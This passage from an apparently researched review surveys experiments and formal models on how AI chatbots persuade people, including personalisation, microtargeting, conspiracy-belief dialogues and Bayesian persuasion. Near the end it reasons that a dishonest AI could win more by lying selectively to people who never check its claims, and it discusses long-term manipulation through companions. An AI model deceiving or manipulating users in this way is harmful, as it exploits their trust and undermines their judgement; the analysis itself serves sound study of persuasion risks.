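The effects of accuracy and liking are also hard to separate. When participants received feedback, they liked the AI more if it had been right. People who like an AI may also be slower to notice its mistakes or quicker to excuse them. Attachment could therefore help an AI stay credible after a mistake, even if it doesn't make correct answers more credible.

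An experiment could test this by randomly giving people a warm or a cold assistant that is either reliable or unreliable on everyday tasks with clear answers. After a few weeks, the same assistant would try to change their minds about a political issue. Comparing the four groups would show whether warmth adds to persuasion, whether it reduces the effect of mistakes, and whether credibility earned on everyday tasks carries over to politics. None of the experiments described here tested whether credibility carries over in this way, though this may be the most likely way for a general-purpose assistant to gain political influence.

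## Does an AI persuade better when it knows more about the person?

Information about the person usually makes an AI only slightly more persuasive. In the largest test, part of the *Levers* experiments, the average gain was 0.43 points on a 0–100 scale. Some smaller studies report bigger gains, but most used weaker comparisons or did not measure changes of opinion. In nearly all of this research, the AI had only a few facts or sentences about each real person.

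### Demographic facts

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared targeted messages with generic ones, which are a useful baseline because they are written without knowing anything about the reader. They asked 8,587 Americans for facts about themselves, such as age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote 200-word arguments, each on one of four issues. Some people read a generic argument, and others read one fitted to between one and nine of their attributes. A third group read an argument fitted to the wrong attributes, so a retired Republican might have read one meant for a young Democrat. A control group read nothing.

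| Issue | Generic message | Fitted to the reader | Fitted to somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The numbers are persuasive effects in percentage points. On average, the targeted messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect of targeting between a loss of 3.6 points and a gain of 0.8. Giving GPT-4 more attributes of the person didn't clearly help either, since each extra one added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

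On NATO, GPT-4 did make some use of the information it had about readers. Messages tailored to the reader were 4.7 points more persuasive than messages tailored to somebody else, but the generic message beat both. Perhaps the strongest argument for NATO works on most people, and tailoring the message means replacing that argument with a weaker one. Hackenburg and Margetts also suspect that GPT-4 relied on demographic stereotypes, which would have made its tailoring crude. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their critics that the result doesn't rule out gains from AI personalisation. In the American experiments by Argyle and colleagues, tailored messages weren't clearly better than generic ones either.

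### Short debates with GPT-4

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paired 900 people with either another participant or GPT-4 for a ten-minute debate on a question such as whether students should wear uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

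People who debated GPT-4 when it had facts about them had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without such facts (95% interval 26% to 161%). This comparison changes both the opponent and the information. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by an estimated 22%, so the facts account for the rise from 1.22 to 1.81 times the odds with an uninformed human, an increase of about 49%. There were around 150 people in each group, and if the information made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 4% of the time. Human debaters gained nothing detectable from the same facts.

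The uninformed GPT-4 was also a weak opponent. The researchers limited it to one or two sentences in each of the debate's three stages. People who debated it tended to move away from its position and towards the side they had been randomly assigned, so some may have talked themselves into a view they didn't hold at the start.

The word limit could explain why personalisation helped here. An AI that can write only six sentences has to choose its arguments carefully, and knowing that someone is a retired teacher may help it choose. Such details may matter less in a conversation with room for 20 claims, because the AI can cover most of the arguments that might work.

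### Messages matched to personality

Psychologists often describe personality with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to write advertisements for people with particular traits, using prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic." Their seven studies, with 1,788 people in total, also tested political appeals and messages about exercise. Of 33 tests, 30 had results in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

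Most of these tests only measured how persuasive people found a message. The effects were weaker when researchers asked what people would pay. In a preregistered study where each person saw only one version of each message, people rated matched messages higher but weren't clearly willing to pay or donate more. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relies on ratings. Its participants found real political ads from Facebook more persuasive when the wording suited how open to experience they were.

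Most of the tests by Matz and colleagues compared a message that suited someone's personality with one that suited a different personality. A matched message can be more persuasive than a mismatched one without being more persuasive than a generic one, as the NATO results show.

Only the last study included generic ads. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured and had ChatGPT write each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers. People who saw a personalised ad for Rome first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw a generic one first, and said they would pay $117 more, on a slider that went up to $2,000. For the trainers, neither difference was distinguishable from zero. A holiday gives a writer more to adapt, since the ad can describe nightlife to an extravert and ruins to a curious person.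 But the generic ads came from a single-sentence prompt, and more carefully written ones might have worked as well as the personalised ads.

AI may also have less of an edge over human writers when ads are personalised. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues found that people preferred AI and human ads about equally often when the ads were written for particular personalities. When the ads used general appeals such as authority and scarcity, people preferred the AI's version 59% of the time. These were separate experiments with different kinds of ads, so the contrast is only suggestive.

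### The target's own views and reasons

Two people of the same age and party can oppose a policy for completely different reasons, so their stated reasons should be more useful to a persuader than demographics. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- They added the person's initial rating and written explanation to the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on persuasive conversations labelled with this information and nine demographic and political facts.
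- They trained a reward model that also used all of this information.

The average gain was 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method gained more than one point in any experiment. The effect is probably real, but it is only about a fifth as large as the gain from prompting the models to use facts and evidence.

Sample size helps explain why smaller studies can report much larger gains. Suppose opinions have an unexplained standard deviation of 18 points, as in the earlier rent-cap example. With 150 people in each group, the 95% interval extends about 4 points either side of the estimate. If the true gain is 0.43 points, a study of that size can find a clear benefit only by overestimating it roughly tenfold. Each group would need more than 13,000 people for the interval around an estimate of 0.43 to exclude zero. The debate result isn't necessarily a fluke, because GPT-4's short replies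 may have made personalisation more valuable. But journals are more likely to publish a small study, and newspapers to report it, if it happens to find a large effect.

The generic version was also much more persuasive in the *Levers* experiments, because the models had several minutes and often many facts. That probably left less for personalisation to add than in a six-sentence debate or a one-paragraph advertisement.

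### Answering the reasons behind a conspiracy belief

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed, using evidence aimed at their own version of it. A control group had an unrelated conversation with the AI. The paper challenged some psychologists' view that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet psychological needs, which would make evidence almost useless against them.

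The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, so someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would typically fall to about 64. The effect was still there two months later and also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Participants became less confident in other conspiracy theories too, even though they had discussed only one.

The researchers have since had to correct the paper. They told *Science* that they hadn't applied their screening criteria consistently in the published analysis, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. They maintained that their reanalysis upheld the findings, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. They released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and the reduction is still about 20%.

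In a statement published by MIT Sloan, Pennycook concluded that evidence matters as long as it relates to what people actually believe. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because the control group talked about an unrelated topic. The 20% is therefore the effect of the whole conversation, and equally good evidence that ignored the person's reasons might have worked nearly as well.

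*Just the facts* describes later experiments that removed or changed parts of the conversation, testing eight versions on 1,297 people. The effect persisted when the AI said it wanted to change their minds, when it wrote concisely, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without any counterevidence. The paper attributes the effect to "factual, targeted counterarguments", but removing the facts shows only that they are necessary, and doesn't establish that they need to be targeted.

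Who people think they are talking to seems to matter less. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. The label made no detectable difference. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience. The study had no neutral conversation for comparison and kept only people who started with at least 50% confidence, so some of the fall may have been drift towards the middle. For health conspiracies, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots work despite people seeing them as AI.

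One study comes closer to testing the effect of tailoring. Researchers recruited 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. Some had at least five rounds of conversation with a chatbot about their own theory, some read a fact sheet with 15 cited pieces of information, and the rest discussed cats and dogs. The fact sheet provided evidence without tailoring, but the conversation also took longer and let people ask questions, so the comparison can't show how much the tailoring contributed.

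### What an AI learns during the conversation

An AI that starts a conversation knowing nothing about someone soon learns about them from their replies. Suppose a woman opposes rent caps because her parents live on the income from a flat they let. If the AI's prompt includes this reason, the AI can address it in its first message. Otherwise, she will probably mention her parents in her first reply, and the AI can address her reason in its second message.

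The "non-personalised" conversations in the *Levers* experiments were therefore already partly tailored. For the models that received people's reasons in the prompt, the small gain came mostly from having those reasons a turn or two early. That gain could be small even if conversations persuade largely by answering people's own objections.

Conversations were around 3 points more persuasive than written messages. The extra time and arguments probably account for some of that advantage, so learning about people on the spot probably added a few points at most.

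Researchers could measure this directly by showing each person messages an AI wrote to someone else with the same initial opinion. These messages would be just as long and factual, but they would often answer objections the reader didn't have. Hackenburg and Margetts did something similar with their wrongly targeted messages, but the AI had no replies to respond to when it wrote them.

Knowing about the person may matter more for private decisions than for politics. An AI can make a good case for rent caps to a stranger, but a good case for leaving a job depends on the person's savings, health and family. In one arm of *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, people brought a real decision of their own, and a model turned it into a statement such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." Most experiments on personalisation have used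 public issues and products, where personal details are least likely to change which argument is best.

### Working out what one person believes

A persuader has to obtain useful information about someone and then use it well, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. In MindGames, a persuasion game that Moore, Cooper and colleagues published in 2025, the persuader chose which facts to reveal to a simple computer program with fixed preferences. OpenAI's o1-preview did better than human players when it was given those preferences but worse when it had to discover them, apparently because the humans knew to ask. That model dates from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

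*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model tried to change a client's opinion, help with a psychological problem or get agreement to an everyday request. A language model simulated each client from a written profile of the client's personality and way of speaking, and also scored the conversations.

In the debates, giving the persuader the client's full profile raised its average score for persuasive effect by 18%, or a little under one point on a nine-point scale. Inaccurate profiles made little difference, so the models were responding to the content of the profiles. But using a profile is much easier in the simulation than in real life, because the persuader sees the same text that tells the client how to behave, while no description of a real person contains everything that determines their reaction.

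Han and colleagues checked their simulation by having five real people hold 50 conversations with an AI, then having simulated versions of the same people hold matching conversations. Scores for the real and simulated conversations correlated only moderately, at between 0.45 and 0.50. The check didn't test whether a profile helps an AI persuade a real person.

### Years of somebody's posts

In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) used data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any comment that changes their mind. For each post, they had an average of 784 earlier posts and comments by the same person. Their system searches this history for relevant items, summarises them in a short profile, and predicts whether a given comment will change that person's mind.

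With one of Meta's Llama models, the profile raised the F1 score from 33% to 47%. F1 combines the share of successful comments the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The profile helped much less on a second measure, how often the model ranks a comment that changed the person's mind above one that didn't. That rose from about 65% without any history to 68% with the profile. For GPT-4o mini, this second measure fell slightly.

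Other ways of summarising people's histories often gave worse predictions than using no history, at least on the F1 score. Most of what someone has written on Reddit is unrelated to the opinion under discussion, and a general summary may lead a model to give less weight to the argument. Knowing more about a person therefore helps only if the system can find the few relevant details.

Better predictions could help an AI choose between possible replies, as the reward model did in the *Levers* experiments, but an improvement from 65% to 68% would probably add little. The researchers only predicted the outcomes of old discussions and didn't test whether their system could persuade anyone.

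In *MERIT*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built a memory system for an AI that talks to the same customer year after year. The system stores what happened in each session, signs of the customer's trust, the concessions each side made, and which persuasion strategies worked. It also keeps notes on why those strategies worked and adds these notes to the prompt before the next conversation.

The system scored higher than other memory systems on every measure, and its persuasive appeal was rated 4.10 out of 5 with one underlying model and 4.74 with another. But the customers were 60 invented characters who renewed their car insurance every year from 2015 to 2025, and whose behaviour changed after events such as an accident or a loss of income. Language models wrote most of the 643 conversations, although people wrote some of the customers' lines and checked the results. Real customers might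 change in less predictable ways, and a high score for appeal doesn't show that any of them would renew.

### Heart rate and pupil size

An AI can also use information that people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In two of each person's four conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size after every turn. The researchers told participants about this only halfway through the session.

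Opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the AI on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements (interval 0.06 to 1.07). That equals 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, far more than any gain from personalisation in the *Levers* experiments. People shifted towards the AI in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

The model's instructions, rather than the measurements, may explain the gain. When the model received the measurements, it was also told to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt to it. The other conversations had neither the data nor these instructions. The model then asked fewer questions and argued more directly, which could have made it more persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate. Giving the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate would have separated the two explanations. The study also had so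 few participants that the true gain could be much smaller than the measured one.

### Months of real personal history

None of these experiments tested whether having months of a person's real history makes an AI better at changing that person's mind. The Reddit research used real histories that could stretch back years, but only to predict persuasion. The insurance research used ten years of history, but for fictional customers. In the month-long British study of warm and cold models, some people talked to an AI that could use their earlier chats, but it wasn't trying to change a particular opinion.

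In the experiments that measured persuasion of real people, the AI had much less information about them. Participants in the *Levers* experiments had written down their reasons only minutes earlier, about an issue they might never have considered. An assistant that someone has used every day for a year could have records of their worries, their spending, the advice they ignored and the arguments that changed their mind. A gain of 0.43 points from a short explanation and a few demographic facts is weak evidence about what an AI could do with such records.

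## How much could a detailed model of someone's beliefs add in principle?

Knowing what someone believes helps a persuader only if it leads to a different message that works better on that person than the one everybody else would get. Two simple models show how much this could help. In one, the persuader picks the argument that suits each person. In the other, the persuader decides how much evidence to reveal to people who need different amounts of it to be persuaded.

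### Choosing an argument for each person

Suppose an AI has five arguments for a rent cap that are equally persuasive on average, but each works better on some people than on others. Let τ be the standard deviation of an argument's effect from person to person, in points on the opinion scale. If τ is 1, an argument that moves people by 8 points on average moves about two-thirds of them by 7 to 9 points.

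The AI can't observe the fit in advance, so it has to predict it. Let ρ be the correlation between predicted and true fit, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect knowledge. Sensible predictions vary less than the truth does, with a standard deviation of ρ × τ. If the AI always uses the argument with the best prediction, its average gain over giving everyone the same argument is:

gain = ρ × τ × *c*

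Here *k* is the number of arguments, and *c* is the expected largest of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). With five arguments, *c* is 1.16, so a τ of 1 and a ρ of 0.3 give a gain of about 0.35 points. Perfect knowledge (a ρ of 1) would give 1.16 points. The same calculation applies to the reward model's choice among candidate replies.

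| Number of arguments | Gain with ρ = 0.3 | Gain with ρ = 0.6 | Gain with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |

The table assumes that the spread τ is 1, and every figure in it is proportional to τ. Going from 5 arguments to 100 only about doubles the gain, even if the AI can find 100 arguments that are equally good and really different. τ therefore limits how much the AI can gain from knowing a person. If the same arguments work equally well on everyone, τ is zero and even perfect knowledge of a person adds nothing.

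### Why one good message is hard to beat

Arguments are rarely equally good, and a small difference in their average effect can eliminate the gain from matching them to people. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) illustrates this with a shop that can text customers either that a sale ends today or that few items are left. In one hypothetical experiment, customers spend an average of 24.5 after the first message and 26.5 after the second, and matching messages to their incomes raises the average to 26.9. In another, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5. Responses depend on income just as much as before, but matching adds nothing because the second message is better for practically everyone.

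The same thing happens with two arguments and a τ of 1. Perfect knowledge adds 0.56 points if the arguments are equally good on average, 0.20 if one is a point better, and 0.05 if one is two points better. If ρ is 0.3, the gain with a one-point difference falls from 0.20 to about 0.001 points. In the *Levers* experiments, the information prompt was 2.3 points ahead of the plain prompt. With a gap that large, an AI should give everybody facts unless people differ a lot in which strategy suits them.

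Research on campaign messages suggests that such differences are common. *What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022) found that one message can be many times more effective than another for the same purpose, while tailoring messages to different groups' values had unreliable results. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that 51 American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The differences between advertisements were small but meaningful, and common theories of persuasion were of limited use in predicting which would do best. A campaign may therefore gain more from testing its messages on a few thousand strangers than from studying each voter.

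### How much people's responses differ

Some people are easier to persuade than others, regardless of the argument. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments varied with how much people knew about the topic and how involved they were in it. Knowing about such differences can help a persuader choose whom to talk to, but not what to say.

To get τ, we have to remove this shared part. In Shchetkina and Berman's model, that means:

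τ = σ × √(1 − *m*)

Here σ is the total spread in people's responses to one message, and *m* is the correlation between the same person's responses to different messages. If *m* is 0.8, only 45% of the spread is useful for choosing a message.

Shchetkina and Berman applied their model to two large experiments in which Americans received text reminders to get a flu shot. One tested 22 reminders on Walmart customers, and the other tested 19 on patients of two health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger. In an earlier draft, *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Targeting?* (2024), they put the correlation between responses to different reminders at 0.65 for Walmart and 0.81 for the health systems. By the formula, 59% of the spread was usable for Walmart and 44% for the health systems. But the total spread was about 3.5 times as large among the patients, so the patients still had more to gain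 from a well-chosen reminder.

Choosing the reminder for each person raised vaccination by 4% over the best single reminder at Walmart and by 18% in the health systems. Since about 31% of people got vaccinated after the best single reminder in both experiments, these gains are roughly 1 and 6 percentage points. The gain in the health systems is surprisingly large, given that the reminders there raised vaccination by only 1.8 points on average. It is also uncertain, since the five methods compared in the earlier draft gave gains there of 3% to 13%.

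The larger gain came mostly from better information. The health systems' records included patients' weight, whether they smoked and whether they had had flu shots in previous years. This is some of the best evidence that knowing someone's relevant history can make messages more effective, though it comes from prewritten texts and a yes-or-no action. Shchetkina and Berman also calculate that making the reminders less alike would help more than increasing the spread of responses by the same percentage. An AI might be good at varying the messages, since it can write a new argument for each person instead of choosing among 19 similar ones.

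### Political advertisements

The best-known estimate in politics comes from *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues. They showed video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 Americans and trained a model to predict which ones worked best on which people. They then tested the model's choices on over 5,000 other people, as MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes. Targeting by a single attribute, such as party, was about 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best advertisement. Targeting by more attributes, up to four, added nothing further.

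A percentage gain like this can look large because video advertisements have small effects. If the best advertisement moved opinions by 3 points, targeting would add 2.1 points. For a chatbot that already moves opinions by 10 points, the same 2.1 points would be an increase of only about a fifth.

The advantage also depended on the issue. According to Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm that summarised the study, targeting had more than double the effect of the best single message on immigration. When the researchers instead chose which issue to raise with each person, targeting did no better than showing everyone one well-tested advertisement.

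One likely reason more attributes didn't help is that each extra attribute leaves less data on each group. If 1,000 people see an advertisement, splitting them by party into three groups leaves over 300 in each, but splitting them by four attributes with three levels each makes 81 groups of about 12, far too few to measure a small effect. Knowing more about a person then does little to raise ρ, because the persuader doesn't know how people like that respond. David Rand, one of the researchers, made the related point to MIT News that a company can see whether somebody bought its product, while a campaign rarely learns whether it changed a vote.

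Judgement may not make up for limited knowledge of an audience. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaigners struggle to set aside their own reaction to an advertisement when predicting how it will affect people unlike them.

Other evidence suggests that τ is modest even where we might expect it to be large. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) reports that very fine targeting was not unusually persuasive on climate policy either, even though different groups prefer different policies, which ought to favour closely tailored appeals. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a study of Facebook advertisements and openness, simulated matching every advertisement perfectly to its reader's personality instead of being off by a typical amount. With perfect matching, 2,490 more people out of 100,000 would rate their advertisement above the midpoint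 for persuasiveness. Compared with the worst possible match, which no campaign would deliberately choose, the gain was 11,405.

### A small gain can hide a large spread

None of these studies measures τ directly, because a person can hear only one argument first. They measure only ρ × τ, the part of the fit that their data can predict.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added 0.43 points on average. If the AI was in effect choosing among five lines of argument, ρ × τ was about 0.37. It could be that people differ little in what persuades them (τ = 1) and the AI predicted the fit fairly well (ρ = 0.37). Perfect knowledge would then raise the average gain to only 1.2 points. But it could also be that people differ much more (τ = 4) and the AI predicted the fit poorly (ρ = 0.09), because a few sentences about someone's reasons reveal so little. Perfect knowledge would then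 raise the gain to about 4.7 points. The experiment fits both possibilities equally well, but an AI with years of somebody's conversations would have much more to gain from personalisation in the second.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A persuader can also choose how much to reveal. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance of guilt and convicts if her estimate rises to at least 50%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to order, but must report the result honestly. The judge knows all this and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability.

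With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With one that reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants out of every 100. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less precise investigation, which points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the chance of guilt is 30 out of 60, or exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

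No investigation can do better, because the judge's belief in guilt, averaged over the possible results, has to stay at 30%. Here her belief is 50% in six cases out of ten and 0% in the other four, which averages 30%. More generally, the highest possible conviction rate is her starting belief divided by the belief she needs to convict, in this case 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

### Judges who need different amounts of evidence

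Now suppose half the judges need to be 75% sure. A prosecutor who knows which judge is which can run a different investigation for each. The lenient judges convict 60% of the time and the strict ones 40% (0.3 / 0.75), for an average of 50%.

A prosecutor who doesn't know each judge's threshold has to use the same investigation for everyone. An investigation designed for the lenient judges wins 60% of their cases and none of the strict judges' cases, or 30% overall. One designed for the strict judges wins 40% of all cases, since the lenient judges will convict on that evidence too. No mixture of the two does better, so knowing each judge's threshold raises the share of cases won by 10 percentage points, to 50%.

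All the extra convictions are of innocent people. An investigation designed for strict judges points to guilt for the 30 guilty defendants and only 10 innocent ones, so a lenient judge who sees it decides 90 of 100 cases correctly. Once the prosecutor knows she is lenient, she convicts 30 innocent defendants and decides only 70 cases correctly, the same number she would get right by acquitting everyone without an investigation.

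As with τ, knowing the individual helps more when people differ more. If the strict judges had to be certain before convicting, a prosecutor who knew each judge's threshold would win 45% of cases and one who didn't would win 30%, a gap of 15 points. If all the judges needed the same evidence, knowing each judge's threshold would add nothing.

### Asking instead of knowing

Asking the judges how much evidence they need would leave the prosecutor at 40%, because a lenient judge who understands the situation would claim to be strict in order to get the better investigation. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) proves that when the target has two options and the payoffs are linear, as in this example, a persuader who asks people about themselves and adapts to their answers can do no better than one who treats everyone the same.

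However, Kolotilin and colleagues' *Supplement to "Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver"* (2017) shows that asking can achieve more when the target has more than two options, as when deciding how much to donate.

People also have to realise how the persuader will use their answers. Somebody who tells a chatbot that they are nearly convinced probably isn't thinking about how this will affect the evidence it shows them next. An AI that can read old conversations has a further advantage, because people had them before they had any reason to hide their views on the subject.

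### When detailed knowledge should pay

The targeting formula assumes that how well arguments fit a person follows a bell curve, with no argument far better than the rest for anyone. If one argument is far better, the formula can underestimate how much it helps to know the person's beliefs. Suppose a woman distrusts a vaccine for one of ten possible reasons, and an argument moves her 10 points if it addresses that reason and not at all otherwise. A persuader who picks one argument at random gains 1 point on average, while one who knows her reason gains 10. The formula would put the difference at under 5 points instead of 9. Knowledge also helps more when one belief supports many others. If the woman's reason is distrust of the health agency, the same argument might also change her mind about several other policies. People who discussed one conspiracy theory with an AI also became less confident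 in others, which suggests that beliefs can be linked in this way.

The value of knowing a person's objection also depends on how common each objection is. If three objections account for 80% of a policy's opponents, a generic message can answer all three, and knowing each person's objection can help only with the remaining 20%. If opponents are spread evenly over 50 objections, a message that answers three of them reaches only 6% of opponents.

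Knowledge of the target probably also helps more when the action is difficult or risky, such as leaving a job, because the obstacles are more personal. People probably also differ more in how sure they need to be before taking a large risk, and knowing the judges' thresholds helped most when those thresholds varied widely.

Finally, knowing more about someone can prevent mistakes. Suppose a generic conversation moves someone by 10 points, a correct personal remark raises that to 11, and a wrong one makes them leave before they have moved at all. The remark is worth making only if the AI is more than about 91% sure of it, since 0.91 × 11 is about 10, the effect of the generic conversation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals and found that messages written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly personalised messages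 beat generic ones in only one of two studies, so the harm from a wrong guess seems more reliable than the benefit from a right one. Readers may also notice when a message doesn't fit them. Gilbert + Tobin reports that in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, people whose message was fitted to somebody else were more likely to say it would appeal to someone very different from them, although the trend was modest.

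### Learning during the conversation

An AI can often learn someone's reasons from their first reply, so having them in advance saves only a turn or two. If knowing them throughout a conversation is worth *g* points, and the AI takes *u* of its *n* turns to find them out, the head start is worth roughly:

*g* × *u* / *n*

If *g* is 3 points and one of the seven turns is lost, the advantage is about 0.43 points. That matches the average gain from personalisation in the *Levers* experiments, but the match isn't evidence for the formula because the 3 points is a guess.

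Listening is a poor substitute for prior knowledge when there is only one message, as with an email or an advertisement. It also fails when people don't know their real reasons or are embarrassed by them. A man might say he opposes a housing development because of traffic when he is mainly worried about the value of his home. Months of earlier conversations might reveal that worry even if seven turns about traffic did not. Prior knowledge could also help an AI decide when to raise a subject, which it has to do before it can learn anything from the conversation.

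### Where real people differ from the models

In the prosecutor's model, evidence can't change average belief. Yet AI conversations move average opinion several points towards whatever position the researchers assign. Some of this shift could occur because people hadn't known about strong evidence, but that can't easily explain why models also succeed when they argue for the opposite side. People probably don't fully allow for how a persuader selects what to tell them. Opinions on rent caps also depend on values, which aren't estimates of a fact and needn't follow the rules of probability.

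The model also assumes that both sides start with the same beliefs. Alonso and Câmara drop this assumption in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. If the judge puts the chance of guilt at 30% but the prosecutor puts it at 80%, the prosecutor expects to win 80% of cases with an investigation that reveals the truth. A prosecutor who shared the judge's belief would expect to win only 30%. Knowing that someone is wrong about a checkable fact can therefore help an honest persuader, who only has to show them the evidence.

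A bigger problem is the assumption that the prosecutor can't hide or distort the result. Kamenica (2019) notes that this gives the persuader more power to commit than other models of communication do. The same outcomes can arise without that power if the persuader publicly chooses how much to find out and can then send only messages that the target can verify. Neither condition usually holds for a chatbot. It can leave out inconvenient facts or make some up, and users rarely know what instructions it has. An adviser's reputation may take the place of commitment, but only where people eventually discover the adviser's lies.

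Without commitment, the 60% limit no longer applies. Suppose all the judges need to be 50% sure of guilt to convict. Half of them believe everything the prosecutor says. The other half check every claim, and the prosecutor loses two later convictions for each lie they catch. A prosecutor who can't tell the two groups apart does best by reporting every result honestly, because lying about the unfavourable ones would lose two convictions for every one it gained. Honest reporting wins 60% of cases. A prosecutor who can tell them apart lies only to the trusting judges, who then always convict, and wins 80% of cases overall. This gain is twice the gain from knowing how much evidence each judge needs. For a dishonest AI, the most useful thing to learn about someone may be which claims they never check.

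## How persuasive could conversational AI become?

If current trends continue, a single conversation with an AI will probably become a few points more persuasive over the next few years. It is much less certain what an AI could do with months of someone's attention and some control over what they read. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes drew a similar distinction in 2021.

### What Barnes predicted

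In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes defines "highly competent persuasion" with a thought experiment. Someone hears that they are about to talk to an AI with a simulated face, that it can show them fake videos, and that it may be lying. They then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI meets the definition if there is about a 50% chance that, for the next few days, the person trusts it more than their other sources of information.

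Barnes also describes two kinds of "moderately competent" persuasion, which work through long contact. One uses a companion designed for a particular person. After some months, there is a 50% chance that the person has bonded with it and that it influences their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Whoever controls the companion chooses those opinions. The other uses an assistant that reliably helps with everyday matters, where people can see whether it was right. They come to trust it more than their friends on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news.

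According to the essay, persuasion is limited mainly by how much personal time a persuader can spend with each target. A partner has years with someone, compared with a canvasser's ten minutes. An AI with ordinary persuasive skill could therefore greatly influence people who spent enough time with it.

Suppose someone talks to an AI for an hour a day and spends 2% of that time on immigration, or about 44 ten-minute conversations a year. If each conversation moves the person by one point and 15% of the effect lasts, the AI would shift their opinion by 6.6 points over the year. The AI that beat the expert persuaders moved people by 12.9 points in one conversation, but only 1.9 points remained months later. The weaker persuader would therefore have more than three times the lasting effect, provided that its arguments don't become less effective with repetition.

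Barnes estimated the chance that about $100 million of extra work could produce a persuasive AI system at least a year before AI could make plans spanning months. The estimates were 15% for highly competent persuasion and 30% for each moderate kind, though Barnes called the numbers "very made-up". Once AI can plan that far ahead, Barnes expected persuasion to matter mostly as one of its tools.

### How the predictions have held up

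Barnes expected convincing conversational AI within five to ten years, and it has arrived roughly on schedule. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, up from 200 million a year earlier, and companion apps had tens of millions of users. Many companies had also begun placing sponsored content in AI chats.

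Chatbots have moved opinions on policy by around 10 points in under ten minutes, so Barnes was too pessimistic about short conversations. Writing before those results, Barnes cited the small effects of political canvassing and propaganda as a reason to doubt that brief contact changes political views. That doubt fits the 2024 US presidential race better, where each chatbot moved preferences by only about 1.4 points.

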